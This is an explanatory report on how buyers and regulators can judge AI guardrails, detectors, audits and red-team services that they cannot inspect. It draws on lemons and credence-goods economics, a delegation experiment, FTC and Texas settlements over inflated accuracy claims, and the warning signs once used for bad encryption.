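# How buyers can vet AI safety and governance products they cannot inspect

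## AI safety and governance products, and why their quality is hard to see

AI assurance is evidence, usually from someone other than the maker, that an AI system does what its maker says it does. Companies sell assurance products, meaning any tool, service, audit or certificate that is supposed to make AI systems safer or to show that they are safe or comply with a rule. Some are software that runs continuously alongside an AI system, while others produce a report or a badge. Vendors often don't disclose how their products work, and the people who must decide whether to rely on them often have no way to inspect them.

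The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at over 524, with about 12,500 employees and roughly £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024. It describes the quality of what these companies sell as "currently unclear". Some organisations certify competence in AI assurance, but UKAS, the national accreditation service, has accredited none of them. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. That figure concerns what the tools measure and is not a failure rate.

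### What vendors sell, and who relies on it

A guardrail is software that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Its vendor promises that fewer harmful answers will reach users, without too many harmless requests being refused. That promise depends on both the miss rate, which is the share of harmful cases the product lets through, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. Either rate alone is not enough to assess a guardrail, since one that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

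Detectors of AI-made content score how likely it is that a machine produced an essay, picture or recording. The same two error rates apply, but here a false alarm can wrongly implicate a person, such as a student who then has to prove they wrote their own essay.

Red-team services sell the labour of staff who try to make a client's system fail and then report how they did it. The client pays for the thoroughness of the search. A governance or compliance platform is closer to office software. It lists a company's AI systems, stores risk assessments and matches them to legal requirements. The vendor promises that the records will satisfy an authority, but whether they do may have little to do with how the AI behaves. In an audit, an outside examiner compares a system, or the organisation that runs it, with a set of criteria and gives an opinion. A certificate records only that the system or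 organisation passed.

In this report, a buyer is anyone who has to decide whether to rely on an AI safety or governance product, even if someone else pays for it. A procurer, such as a hospital about to offer patients a chatbot, decides whether to buy the safety product and what other protection to keep in case it fails. A regulator decides whether a product or certificate counts as evidence that a company has met its duties. An insurer decides whether a client that uses the product poses less risk, and how much to lower the premium.

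The hospital, the insurer and the regulator need different facts. The hospital needs the miss rate on its own patients' messages, and a figure from another company's customers may not help. The insurer can tolerate being wrong about one client if it is right on average across hundreds. The regulator is concerned with how companies will behave once they learn that a particular certificate is enough.

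### What vendors keep secret

Vendors commonly withhold the model inside the product, its rules and thresholds, the test sets they use to measure it, and what they found in earlier clients' systems. They have good reasons for each. A guardrail may be little more than one trained classifier, so a rival with a copy would have the whole product. An attacker with a copy could try different phrasings in private until one got through, then use it on the real target. A test set loses its value once developers can train on the answers. Red-team findings are working attacks on a named client, who will usually have insisted on confidentiality.

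Vendors also struggle to get the information they need from the firms they assess, they told the UK government. Those firms worry about commercial confidentiality, put delivery first, or do not know what risks their systems pose. Some fear that oversharing will create a security problem. So a buyer may be relying on a vendor it cannot inspect to assess a system that the vendor cannot fully inspect.

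Vendors can also have disreputable reasons for secrecy, such as hiding a high miss rate, a test set full of easy cases, or a "proprietary engine" that is a thin layer over another company's model.

Economists have a standard argument for treating a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. If sellers can disclose quality without expense or risk, and buyers can check it, the best seller will disclose. Buyers then mark down everyone who stayed quiet, so the next-best seller discloses too, and this continues until only the worst seller has anything to gain from silence. The argument fails when disclosure is expensive or risky for honest sellers, as it often is in this market. A vendor may withhold details of a classifier to protect it from attackers or to avoid scrutiny, and buyers can't tell which from the silence alone. They can get some evidence from which details the vendor withholds.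 The threat of attack is a good reason to withhold the classifier's weights, the numbers that define it, but a poor reason to withhold its overall miss rate, since an attacker learns almost nothing from a percentage.

### Lemons

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. An owner learns over time whether a car is good, but a buyer cannot tell. Good cars and lemons therefore sell at the same price, which is too low for the owners of good cars.

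The same thing can happen with guardrails. Suppose a careful guardrail is worth $100,000 a year to a buyer and costs its vendor $70,000 to provide, while a careless one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. Half the vendors are careful. A buyer who cannot tell the two kinds of guardrail apart will pay at most their average value, $60,000. Careful vendors would lose $10,000 on every sale at that price, so they leave the market. Buyers realize that only careless guardrails remain and will then pay at most $20,000. Careful guardrails go unsold, even though each sale would have left the buyer and vendor better off by a combined $30,000 a year.

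A market that starts with more careful vendors is still vulnerable to careless ones. On these numbers, careful vendors can stay as long as they make up at least 62.5% of sellers. At 80%, the price could reach $84,000, which leaves a careful vendor a margin of $14,000 and a careless one $74,000. That gives careless vendors a strong incentive to enter, and each one that does lowers the average quality.

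Akerlof also gave a case in which trade stops altogether. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value a car of that quality at three quarters of *p*, so they don't buy. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best cars still on offer then withdraw them.

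Bruce Schneier applied the model to computer security in *A Security Market for Lemons* in 2007. His example was the Secustick, a USB memory stick that was supposed to erase itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said French intelligence had approved it. Testers at the website Tweakers.net found no self-destruct feature, a password check that anyone could bypass, and unencrypted data. Schneier, a professional cryptographer, could not tell whether a rival stick he had been sent was any better. Buyers in that position choose on what they can see. Schneier recalled that the winners among the hundred or so firewall products of the late 1980s and early 1990s were easy to set up and did not annoy people. Reviewers compared firewalls by packets per second because that was easy to measure.

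Akerlof listed several ways that markets protect buyers who cannot judge quality, including guarantees, brand names and licences. These work only if they are harder for bad sellers to obtain than for good ones, and a lax certificate can attract the worst sellers.

### Credence goods

In Akerlof's used-car market, a buyer discovers a lemon by driving it, but buyers of many assurance products never find out whether they bought a bad one. Economists distinguish search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspection, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by use. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers have to take largely on trust. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that later writers have used the term in two senses. In one,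 buyers can tell whether their problem has gone away but do not know what treatment they needed, as with car repairs. In the other, quality is expensive to judge even after purchase, as with food sold as organic.

Assurance products can be credence goods in both senses. A company that commissions a red-team exercise does not know how much testing its system needs, and afterwards it cannot tell from a short list of findings whether the system is sound or the team was careless. A guardrail's false alarms are easier to see than its misses, because users complain about false alarms, while a miss can go unnoticed until it does damage. A year without incidents is weak evidence that either kind of product works, since harm may simply be rare.

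Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe three ways an expert seller can exploit such a buyer. In undertreatment, the seller provides too little service for the problem, such as a two-day test of a system that needed two months. In overtreatment, the seller provides more than the buyer needs, perhaps an elaborate compliance platform for an internal tool that sorts invoices. In overcharging, the seller bills for expert work that a script did. Asking a mechanic for the replaced part helps a motorist guard against overcharging, but a layman can't tell from the part whether it needed replacing. Similarly, detailed test logs help a buyer check that the tests were run, but a buyer without expertise can't tell from them whether those tests were needed.

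There is experimental evidence that the quality of algorithms is also hard to judge. In *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2022) gave 1,263 people an estimation task with an algorithm to advise them, and found that participants could not verify the algorithm's quality even after using it. Explaining how it worked helped them recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Seeing the correct answer after every round improved their decisions. Users of a detector seldom get that feedback, because the student denies the accusation and nobody establishes the truth. Even with feedback, buyers can still misjudge quality. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and peers. Participants paid most for the algorithms' forecasts, which were no better than the others, and kept overpaying after repeated,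 detailed feedback on what the advice had earned them.

### Silver bullets

The discussion so far has assumed that sellers know what they are selling. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that sellers of security don't know this either. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps but can't easily tell whether it prevents burglaries. A burglar hired to test it may be neither honest nor typical, and a real burglar looks for whatever the test left out.

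Grigg put the value of a security product in a formula. Let an attack cost *C* and have probability *p*, so that the expected loss is *Cp*. If the product cuts the cost by a fraction *S* and the probability by a fraction *s*, the remaining loss is *C*(1 − *S*) × *p*(1 − *s*), and the benefit is the difference:

*b* = *Cp*(*S* + *s* − *sS*)

A firm with a 5% chance each year of losing $2 million has an expected annual loss of $100,000. A guardrail that halves the chance without changing the size of the loss is worth $50,000 a year. But nobody knows how much a guardrail reduces the chance, and attackers change that amount by adapting to the product.

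Grigg therefore described security as a market where neither buyers nor sellers have enough information to decide rationally. He called its goods "silver bullets", the software engineers' term for a remedy that people promote without good grounds. He argued that firms in such a market buy what the others have, and call it best practice, because a firm that bought something unusual gets the blame after a breach. Secrecy also suits buyers, because it makes a break easier to hide, even though it may not make a product harder to break.

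He described his evidence for the claim about sellers as anecdotal, and the claim is probably too strong for AI vendors. A guardrail company knows its score on its own test set, how many customers have complained and how much it spent on engineering, but it cannot know what attackers will try next month. The vendor therefore has a smaller advantage over the buyer than its sales material implies.

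Which model fits depends on both the product and the threat. A detector that a publisher runs on submissions from people who are not trying to evade it is close to Akerlof's used car, because the vendor knows roughly how good it is and a buyer with enough labelled samples could find out. Red-team services and audits fit the credence model best, since the vendor knows how hard its people looked and the client mostly does not. Buyers can judge a compliance platform's record-keeping by using it, which makes that part an experience good, but the promise that the records will satisfy a regulator is a credence good. Guardrails are closer to lemons when the danger is ordinary users accidentally getting bad outputs, and closer to silver bullets when it is determined attackers. A buyer facing a lemons problem can resolve most of it by getting the vendor to disclose what it knows. With a silver bullet,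 even full disclosure leaves the main question open, so someone has to produce the missing evidence.

### An experiment with lemons among AI systems

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose when some of the AI systems on offer are bad. The 330 participants, recruited online, each made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and each correct answer earned 30 coins. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, 15%. The pool changed after each decision, so nobody could find one good system and stick with it.

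Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the condition. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy label, which showed a high score for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. Each of the six combinations of lemon count and labelling had 50 participants. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure, meaning they also saw a second label, for data quality, that identified every lemon.

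The researchers assumed from earlier studies that unaided people would be correct about 55% of the time. The table's middle columns follow from the design and show when delegating should beat that figure. The last column shows the measured effect of the accuracy label on earnings, out of a possible 300 coins per task.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a random pick is right | Chance that a pick with a high label is right | Extra coins per task with labels |
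|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 81% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 22.5% | 34% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Without labels, participants adjusted their estimates of the number of lemons in the right direction but far too little. They overestimated the number when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of feedback barely corrected them. Labels did not significantly change how often people delegated. With and without labels combined, participants delegated about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons and still delegated a third when nine were. Labels did help them choose better systems, cutting the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 91% in the pool with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine.

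In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, labels offset roughly two thirds of the earnings people lost when the number of lemons doubled from three to six. Compared with people who faced three lemons and no labels, those who faced six earned 39 coins less per task without labels and 14 less with them. Erlei and colleagues describe the label as strong enough to offset the doubling, which is a somewhat stronger claim than their regression supports. Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task over no disclosure, but participants who had it still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times in ten.

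The design favored labels. They were free, sellers could not manipulate them, and their error rate was fixed and public. Participants also learned after every decision whether it had been right. A lemon that is right 15% of the time on a yes-or-no question does much worse than chance, so it should be easier to detect than a mediocre guardrail that usually works. But the participants were lay people playing for small sums, whereas a hospital or an insurer would have specialists and a contract. Erlei and colleagues add that safety and robustness are harder to put on a label than accuracy, and that users might underestimate such risks even with full disclosure.

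The larger gap is that the sellers were simulated and prices were fixed, so good vendors could not leave the market, and their exit is central to Akerlof's argument. Older market experiments, published by the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, let sellers respond. When sellers could not acquire a reputation for poor quality, only poor products remained. The wish for repeat business was not enough to keep quality up, but a rule requiring truthful advertising or labelling was.

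Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market for credence goods with 936 participants, varying liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Theory predicted that the market would work well if sellers had to supply sufficient quality (liability) or if buyers could verify what they had received. In practice, liability made a large difference and verification a small one at best. Reputation did little, though buyers could track only their own past dealings with a seller. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability sellers often supplied too little quality. Liability was perfect in the experiment because the rules prevented sellers from doing so. A hospital would first have to show that its guardrail was inadequate, which it cannot easily see.

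Buyers may not need to judge quality perfectly, though. Kim (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, models a buyer who can pay to check an expert's recommendation. When checking is prohibitively expensive, the buyer gains nothing from the market, because good recommendations go unused along with bad ones. When checking is free, the expert captures the whole gain. At a range of costs in between, both the buyer and the expert gain.

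## Stating a vendor's claim so that a test could refute it

A buyer wastes money testing a vendor's claim unless some result would show the claim to be false. No result would refute "our guardrail makes your AI safe". If a hospital's chatbot gives a patient a dangerous answer, the vendor can still say that the chatbot is safer than before, or that the hospital chose the wrong settings.

### The parts of a testable claim

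A testable claim has seven parts. The table gives an example of each, using invented figures, for a hospital that wants to stop its chatbot from telling patients to take too much of a medicine. For each part, the last column gives an excuse that it rules out.

| Part | Wording for the hospital | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Product version | Version 4.2 of the guardrail | "You tested the old one." |
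| Kind of case | Chatbot answers that give a dose above the maximum in the hospital's medicines list | "We don't count that as unsafe." |
| Population | Answers this chatbot gave to patients in October and November 2026 | "Your patients are unusual." |
| Error measured | Miss rate and false alarm rate, with two pharmacists deciding which answers are dangerous | "It's still 99% accurate." |
| Threshold | The guardrail blocks every answer it scores at 0.7 or higher | "You should have used the strict setting." |
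| Comparison | The free filter the hospital already runs, on the same answers | "It's better than nothing." |
| Failing result | A miss rate above 5%, a false alarm rate above 1%, or more than half as many misses as the free filter | "Nobody promised perfection." |

The vendor's slogan then becomes a claim such as "At a threshold of 0.7, version 4.2 misses at most 5% of the chatbot answers that recommend an overdose to a patient, blocks at most 1% of the chatbot's other answers, and misses at most half as many overdose recommendations as your free filter does."

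Accuracy, the share of all cases a product gets right, is a poor measure when the harm is rare. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, a guardrail that never blocks anything is 99% accurate. The miss rate and the false alarm rate avoid this problem, but the vendor must give both at the same threshold. Suppose that at a threshold of 0.5 the guardrail misses 2% of dangerous answers and blocks 10% of harmless ones, while at 0.9 it misses 20% and blocks 0.5%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 2% and the 0.5% together, even though no customer could get both at once.

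Even when the error rates hold steady, the share of blocks that are mistakes depends on how common dangerous answers are in the population. If 100 of 10,000 answers are dangerous, a guardrail that just meets the hospital's limits stops 95 dangerous answers and 99 harmless ones, so about half of its blocks are mistakes. If only 10 are dangerous, it stops nine or ten of them and about 100 harmless ones. Staff who review the blocked answers would then find roughly ten mistakes for every dangerous answer, and might stop checking them.

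The comparison shows the hospital what it is paying for. If the free filter already misses only 6% of overdoses, a guardrail that misses 5% adds little, even if 5% looks good on its own. Before the test, the hospital and the vendor also need to agree on what result counts as failure, who settles disputed cases, and how many cases are enough to rule out luck.

The finished claim is much narrower than the slogan because it covers only overdoses, not self-harm, privacy or anything else a hospital might mean by "safe". The vendor would need a separate claim for each of those, and the hospital could then see which dangers have no claim.

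Determined attackers adapt to the guardrail, so no fixed set of cases represents them. The vendor can instead specify the attacker in its claim. For example, it could claim that five experienced testers with two weeks and the same access as a patient will find no reliable way to obtain an overdose answer. The claim would cover only that much effort and the methods known at the time.

A vendor can supply all seven parts without revealing the guardrail's weights, rules or training data. If knowing the exact threshold would help an attacker, the vendor can give the setting a name instead and promise not to change what the name refers to.

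### Claims that no result can refute

Some claims, such as that a product is "responsible", "trustworthy" or "enterprise-grade", specify no outcome. The buyer can ask the vendor to describe an event that would show the product had failed, and then write that event into the claim. Sometimes no such event exists because the product, such as a governance platform, does not act on the AI system. Its vendor can make a testable claim about the records, such as that every AI system in use has an assessment less than a year old, but has no basis for a claim about safety.

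Other vendors treat the absence of incidents as success, though harm may be rare even without their product. If a hospital chatbot with no guardrail has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a year, 95% of hospitals without a guardrail will get through the year without one. A year with no serious incidents across 200 similar hospitals that use the product would be much stronger evidence that it works, since about ten of them would otherwise be expected to have one. To make the claim testable, the vendor needs to state how many incidents it would expect without the product, where that number comes from, and who looks for incidents.

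For very rare disasters, such as a chatbot helping someone to build a biological weapon, nobody can reliably estimate how many to expect, so this fix is not available. The vendor can instead make a claim about something measurable, such as the share of experts' test requests for weapons help that the guardrail blocks. A good score would be useful, but the buyer still would not know how much the product lowers the chance of the disaster.

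Vendors can also reclassify failures as misuse, or even as successes. Workado, which sold a detector of AI-written text, advertised that its product was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic". With that description, the company could dismiss any false alarm by saying that the writer had sounded robotic.

If a vendor claims that a product works when used properly, it should list the conditions of proper use before the test, and every failure under those conditions should count against the claim. The vendor should also report how much of the buyer's real traffic falls outside the conditions, because a guardrail that works only on short messages in English may not work for half of a hospital's patients. If the vendor sells the guardrail to stop misuse, the conditions cannot exclude misuse. None of these changes will help if the contract lets the vendor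 decide after each failure whether the use was proper.

A vendor's claim can look credible but mislead buyers when the vendor applies a real score from one setting to another. A measurement is valid for a particular use if it supports the conclusion drawn from it, so a score that is valid for one buyer can be worthless to another. The law firm Reed Smith summarises a framework from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that addresses this problem. The institute's researchers observed that developers often test a tool on a narrow set of objectives and then make broad claims about its capabilities. The researchers proposed gathering evidence that matches the actual use. Reed Smith suggests that buyers run pilots with several suppliers on real data.

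The best way to check whether a vendor's score applies to the buyer's setting is to run a pilot on the buyer's own cases. The vendor can provide weaker evidence by showing that the score holds up across settings that differ from its original test in the same ways the buyer's does, such as in language, subject or the model that wrote the text. Both kinds of evidence go out of date when the buyer changes its chatbot or people start using a new text generator, so the claim needs a date.

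### The Workado case

The FTC enforces the US federal ban on deceptive business practices. It can act against claims that are false and claims that the seller lacked adequate evidence for when making them. The FTC's *Complaint* against Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, concerned advertisements that ran between November 2022 and June 2024. Workado told customers that its detector could predict "with 98.3% accuracy" whether text was human or AI-generated, including text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard. It also said that the detector was trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

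Two students in Norway made the model inside Workado's detector for an undergraduate thesis on machine-written academic text, and published it for anyone to use. Workado did not train or adjust it. The students had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, they reported that it was 98.2% accurate on abstracts of the same kind and caught 99.7% of the machine-written ones. They called it an academic detector and listed other versions they had trained on Wikipedia text.

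Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other plain prose. The students had also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. According to the FTC, their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written text. Its miss rate therefore rose from 0.3% on research abstracts to nearly 47% on the kind of writing Workado's customers submitted. Workado ran no tests of its own on such writing, or on text from the other AI systems it named.

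When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it said that independent testing had shown an accuracy of just 53% on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". Neither statement makes clear which error was measured. The 53% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught, and the tests were independent of Workado but came from the model's own developers. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. If the 74.5% overall accuracy and the 53.2% detection rate come from the same test, with equal amounts of human and AI text, the model flagged only about 4% of the human writing. Marketers checking whether their AI-written copy would pass as human would often have been falsely reassured, but the model would have wrongly flagged human writing far less often than a coin toss.

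The case ended in a settlement in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025, any claim the company makes about how well its detectors work must not be misleading, and the company must have "competent and reliable evidence" that the claim is true whenever it makes or repeats it. This evidence can be tests, analyses, research or studies. Qualified people must have conducted and evaluated them objectively, and the profession must generally accept them as giving accurate and reliable results. The evidence must be scientific where professionals in the area would consider that appropriate. It must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when considered with all other relevant evidence, so Workado can't rely on one favorable test and ignore several unfavorable ones.

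The FTC also listed the records that Workado must keep about its tests:

- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the methods and metrics
- the test data, their sources, and the proportion of each class of text
- how Workado processed the test data, and how that differed from its processing of the training data
- the steps it took to keep training examples out of the test
- why the data are suitable for the expected uses
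- the statistical analysis, including preliminary tables of right and wrong answers in each class

Any buyer can ask a vendor for the same records. In Workado's case, having to explain why the data suited the expected uses would have exposed the problem, since nobody could have justified testing a marketing tool on research abstracts. Workado must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims, including customers' complaints. It paid no money, the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

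### Other settlements over performance claims

Evolv sold AI weapons scanners to more than 800 American schools. The FTC, which sued Evolv in November 2024, said the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons without flagging harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. Evolv had in effect promised a low miss rate and a low false alarm rate without naming a sensitivity setting that would give a school both. The settlement barred Evolv from misrepresenting either kind of error and let some schools cancel contracts that usually ran for several years.

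IntelliVision claimed that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, was trained on millions of faces, and had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the training images were photos of about 100,000 people and software-generated variants of those photos. Outsiders could check the accuracy claim because it compared IntelliVision with its competitors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests such software. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that IntelliVision's software was not among the hundred best algorithms in those tests. His statement appears in the FTC's *IntelliVision Technologies Corp.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

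"Zero bias" was harder, because people disagree about what bias in software means. Ferguson declined to choose a definition. He argued that since IntelliVision had not given one either, it needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including that its software's error rates were equal across race and sex, which they were not. This was one commissioner's reasoning in a settled case, but if the agency follows it, a vague claim is a bigger legal risk to a vendor than a precise one.

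A vendor can make an easily refutable claim and still sell the product for years, as accessiBe did. The company said its plug-in could make any website meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a published set of criteria for making sites usable by people with disabilities. One advertisement, which the law firm Fredrikson quotes from the FTC's complaint, promised this within 48 hours for $490 a year. A single website that still failed the criteria would refute the claim, and the FTC alleged that the plug-in had failed in several cases on basics such as menus, headings and tables. The FTC ordered the company to pay $1 million and barred it from repeating the claim without evidence.

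Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that drafts clinical notes. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical" rate of hallucination, meaning false or misleading output, below 0.001% and a "severe" rate below 1 per 100,000. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would need the definitions of "critical" and "severe" to learn anything from having both. To support such a rate, someone would have to check roughly 300,000 notes without finding one severe error. The Texas Attorney General found the figures "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. Pieces disputed the state's account of the settlement.

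The Texas terms come closest to requiring a testable claim. The HIPAA Journal reports that, for five years, Pieces must disclose what each advertised metric means and how the company calculated it. Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely, which makes it harder to blame a failure on misuse afterwards. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes an alternative in which an outside auditor substantiates the figures and Pieces need not publish the definitions. A hospital would then rely on the auditor's judgment of what "severe" means.

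American enforcement has continued in 2026, but the cases have been less about measured accuracy. In March the FTC announced a settlement with Air AI that included an $18 million judgment, though the operators will pay only $50,000 because they can't afford the rest. CFO Dive describes the claims as promises about business growth, earnings and refunds. The website Record of Record reports that Cox Media, MindSift and a third defendant agreed to pay $930,000 over claims that AI chose advertisements by listening to people through their devices. The FTC alleged that those claims were false, so the dispute was over whether the product worked as described at all.

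According to Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, the agency has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false statements about their products' capabilities. It could therefore still pursue a vendor that advertises a false error rate.

### How much testing is enough

Evolv, IntelliVision, accessiBe, Pieces and Workado all settled, so no court decided whether their evidence was adequate. The FTC's standard for Workado refers to what is "generally accepted in the relevant fields", but there are few accepted standards for AI detectors and guardrails. Workado's order does not specify how many texts to test, how large a margin of error is tolerable, or how soon to retest after a new language model appears. IntelliVision must record how many images and people it used in a test, but its order sets no minimum for either. Crowell & Moring concluded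 in 2025 that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing.

Courts may also accept less evidence than the FTC wants. *FTC Put to the Test on Inadequate Testing Claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes a case about Insultex House Wrap, a building material whose maker, Innovative Designs, advertised its insulating power. According to a document from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, the company's defence was that a laboratory had run hundreds of tests and certified the results. The FTC argued that the testing was unreliable, but a federal appeals court ruled against the agency in July 2021. Gordon takes the ruling as a sign that courts are often more flexible than the FTC about what gives an advertiser a reasonable basis for a claim. House wrap is also much easier to test than a guardrail, because people look for ways around a guardrail.

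Even a numerical claim can be ambiguous. A vendor that says its guardrail blocks "up to 99% of attacks" might mean that it did so once. JD Supra reports Ferguson's complaint that the FTC has set at least three inconsistent standards for "up to" claims. In 1983 the FTC accepted such a claim if an appreciable number of customers could achieve the maximum, but in a 2012 settlement over energy-saving windows it asked for evidence that all or almost all of them could. A buyer can avoid the problem by asking for the vendor's worst test result as well as its best.

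The FTC also did not require independent testing of Workado's detector. Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had asked for that requirement. In letters published with the final order, the FTC replied that evidence could include independent testing but that the order was already adequate.

Buyers may not see the evidence behind a claim. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the supporting evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The final order mentions a provision on public statements by title but does not include it. Workado must show its test records to the FTC on request but can refuse to show them to a customer.

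## Warning signs in secrecy and sales practice

A customer who never sees a vendor's test records can still see its advertising and hear its answers to questions. Buyers of encryption software were in the same position in the 1990s. They could not judge a product by its output, because good and bad encryption both turn a file into gibberish. Experts therefore drew up lists of warning signs for them. *Snake Oil Warning Signs* (Curtin, 1998), which takes its name from an old American term for quack medicine, grew out of a discussion on a cryptography mailing list. Schneier (1999) gave nine signs in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, with examples from vendors' websites.

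Schneier thought that most sellers of bad encryption meant well. Anyone can design a cipher they cannot break themselves, and an inexperienced designer concludes that nobody else can break it. Most of these warning signs therefore suggest ignorance more than fraud, and a salesperson's sincerity is not evidence of quality.

### The signs and the reasons behind them

Both lists warn against secret algorithms. Curtin argues that attackers can take a program apart to see how it works, so secrecy mainly keeps out honest reviewers. Schneier gives the example of Axent, which tried to pass off XOR as real encryption. XOR is a simple operation that gives almost no protection when used carelessly, and nobody noticed Axent was using it until someone looked inside the compiled code.

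Secrecy is a weaker warning sign in AI assurance than in cryptography. A vendor with a secret cipher was rejecting free, published ciphers that experts had spent years trying to break. Schneier later stopped running a regular column on bad encryption, partly because almost everyone had moved to standard libraries. No published guardrail has a comparable record, so a vendor that trains its own is not rejecting a proven alternative.

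Curtin treated claims of "revolutionary breakthroughs" as a warning sign because real advances in cryptography appear in the research literature, and professionals wait years before trusting them. Waiting that long isn't practical for guardrails, which would be obsolete by then. Curtin also told buyers to avoid products based on neural networks, which would now rule out most guardrails. The warning sign still works if buyers apply it only to vendors that say they have solved a problem researchers openly describe as unsolved, such as stopping every jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety rules). Those vendors should have unusually good evidence.

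Invented jargon suggests that a vendor has not read the literature. Schneier quoted an advertisement for a "unique in-house developed incremental base shift algorithm", which meant nothing to him. This sign is less reliable now, because any vendor can have a language model write fluent technical prose. AI researchers also coin new terms constantly, so an unfamiliar one may be genuine. A buyer can ask the vendor who else uses the term and how it relates to the miss rate.

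Claims that a product is unbreakable are a warning sign in AI safety for almost the same reasons as in cryptography. Curtin noted that they usually depend on a narrow definition of "break". The one-time pad, for example, is a cipher that provably keeps a message secret, but only if the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Even then, an attacker can alter the message. Guardrail vendors have no comparable proof for ordinary language, so "jailbreak-proof" is an even worse claim than "unbreakable" was. However, buyers should check who made the claim. A magazine article about EverCrypt, an encryption library, made Schneier suspicious, but the developer's own description was measured and the project was good.

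Empty endorsements are also a warning sign in AI products, as they were in encryption products. Curtin warned about unnamed "experienced security experts" and press reviews by people who could not analyze a cipher. Schneier gave the example of WinXFiles, an image viewer that reviewers rated highly although it stored a thinly disguised copy of the password in each encrypted file. He advised asking for the experts' names and a copy of their review. An AI vendor that cites "leading safety researchers" should be able to supply both, or at least let the buyer speak to one of them.

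### Exclusive claims

Some vendors say that only they can do what they offer, or that nobody outside the company is qualified to judge it. *No One Has Secretly Broken RSA-2048 or RSA-4096* (Ivezic, 2026) describes such a pitch from sellers of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. They tell security managers that someone has already broken the widely used RSA encryption scheme, that the proof is secret, and that the customer needs their product immediately. One vendor said that it had itself broken RSA, with an algorithm it had been developing with intelligence agencies since 2017. Ivezic runs a consultancy in this field, so he has a commercial interest too, but a buyer can check his main argument without trusting him.

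A buyer who cannot inspect a product can normally compare it with rival products or ask an independent expert. A vendor that says "only we can do this" claims to have no rivals, and if it also says "no one else is qualified", it dismisses every outside critic in advance. A buyer who accepts both claims can get evidence about the product only from the vendor.

A vendor may be right that it is the only one selling a type of product, especially if it was first. But people can often judge a product they could not have made. A pharmacist who doesn't know how a chatbot's guardrail works can still tell whether the chatbot recommended an overdose. Buyers can also compare a unique product with the alternatives, such as the hospital's free filter or no product at all.

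Large vendors need outside review too. In another 1999 issue of his newsletter, Schneier argued that no company outside the military could afford to vet a new cipher alone. Microsoft designed its own system for private internet connections, PPTP, with its own methods for authenticating users and generating keys. All of these were badly flawed, but the flaws became public only when Schneier's firm published them in 1998. A committee designed the rival system, IPSec, in public, and reviewers broke several proposed parts before those parts reached the standard.

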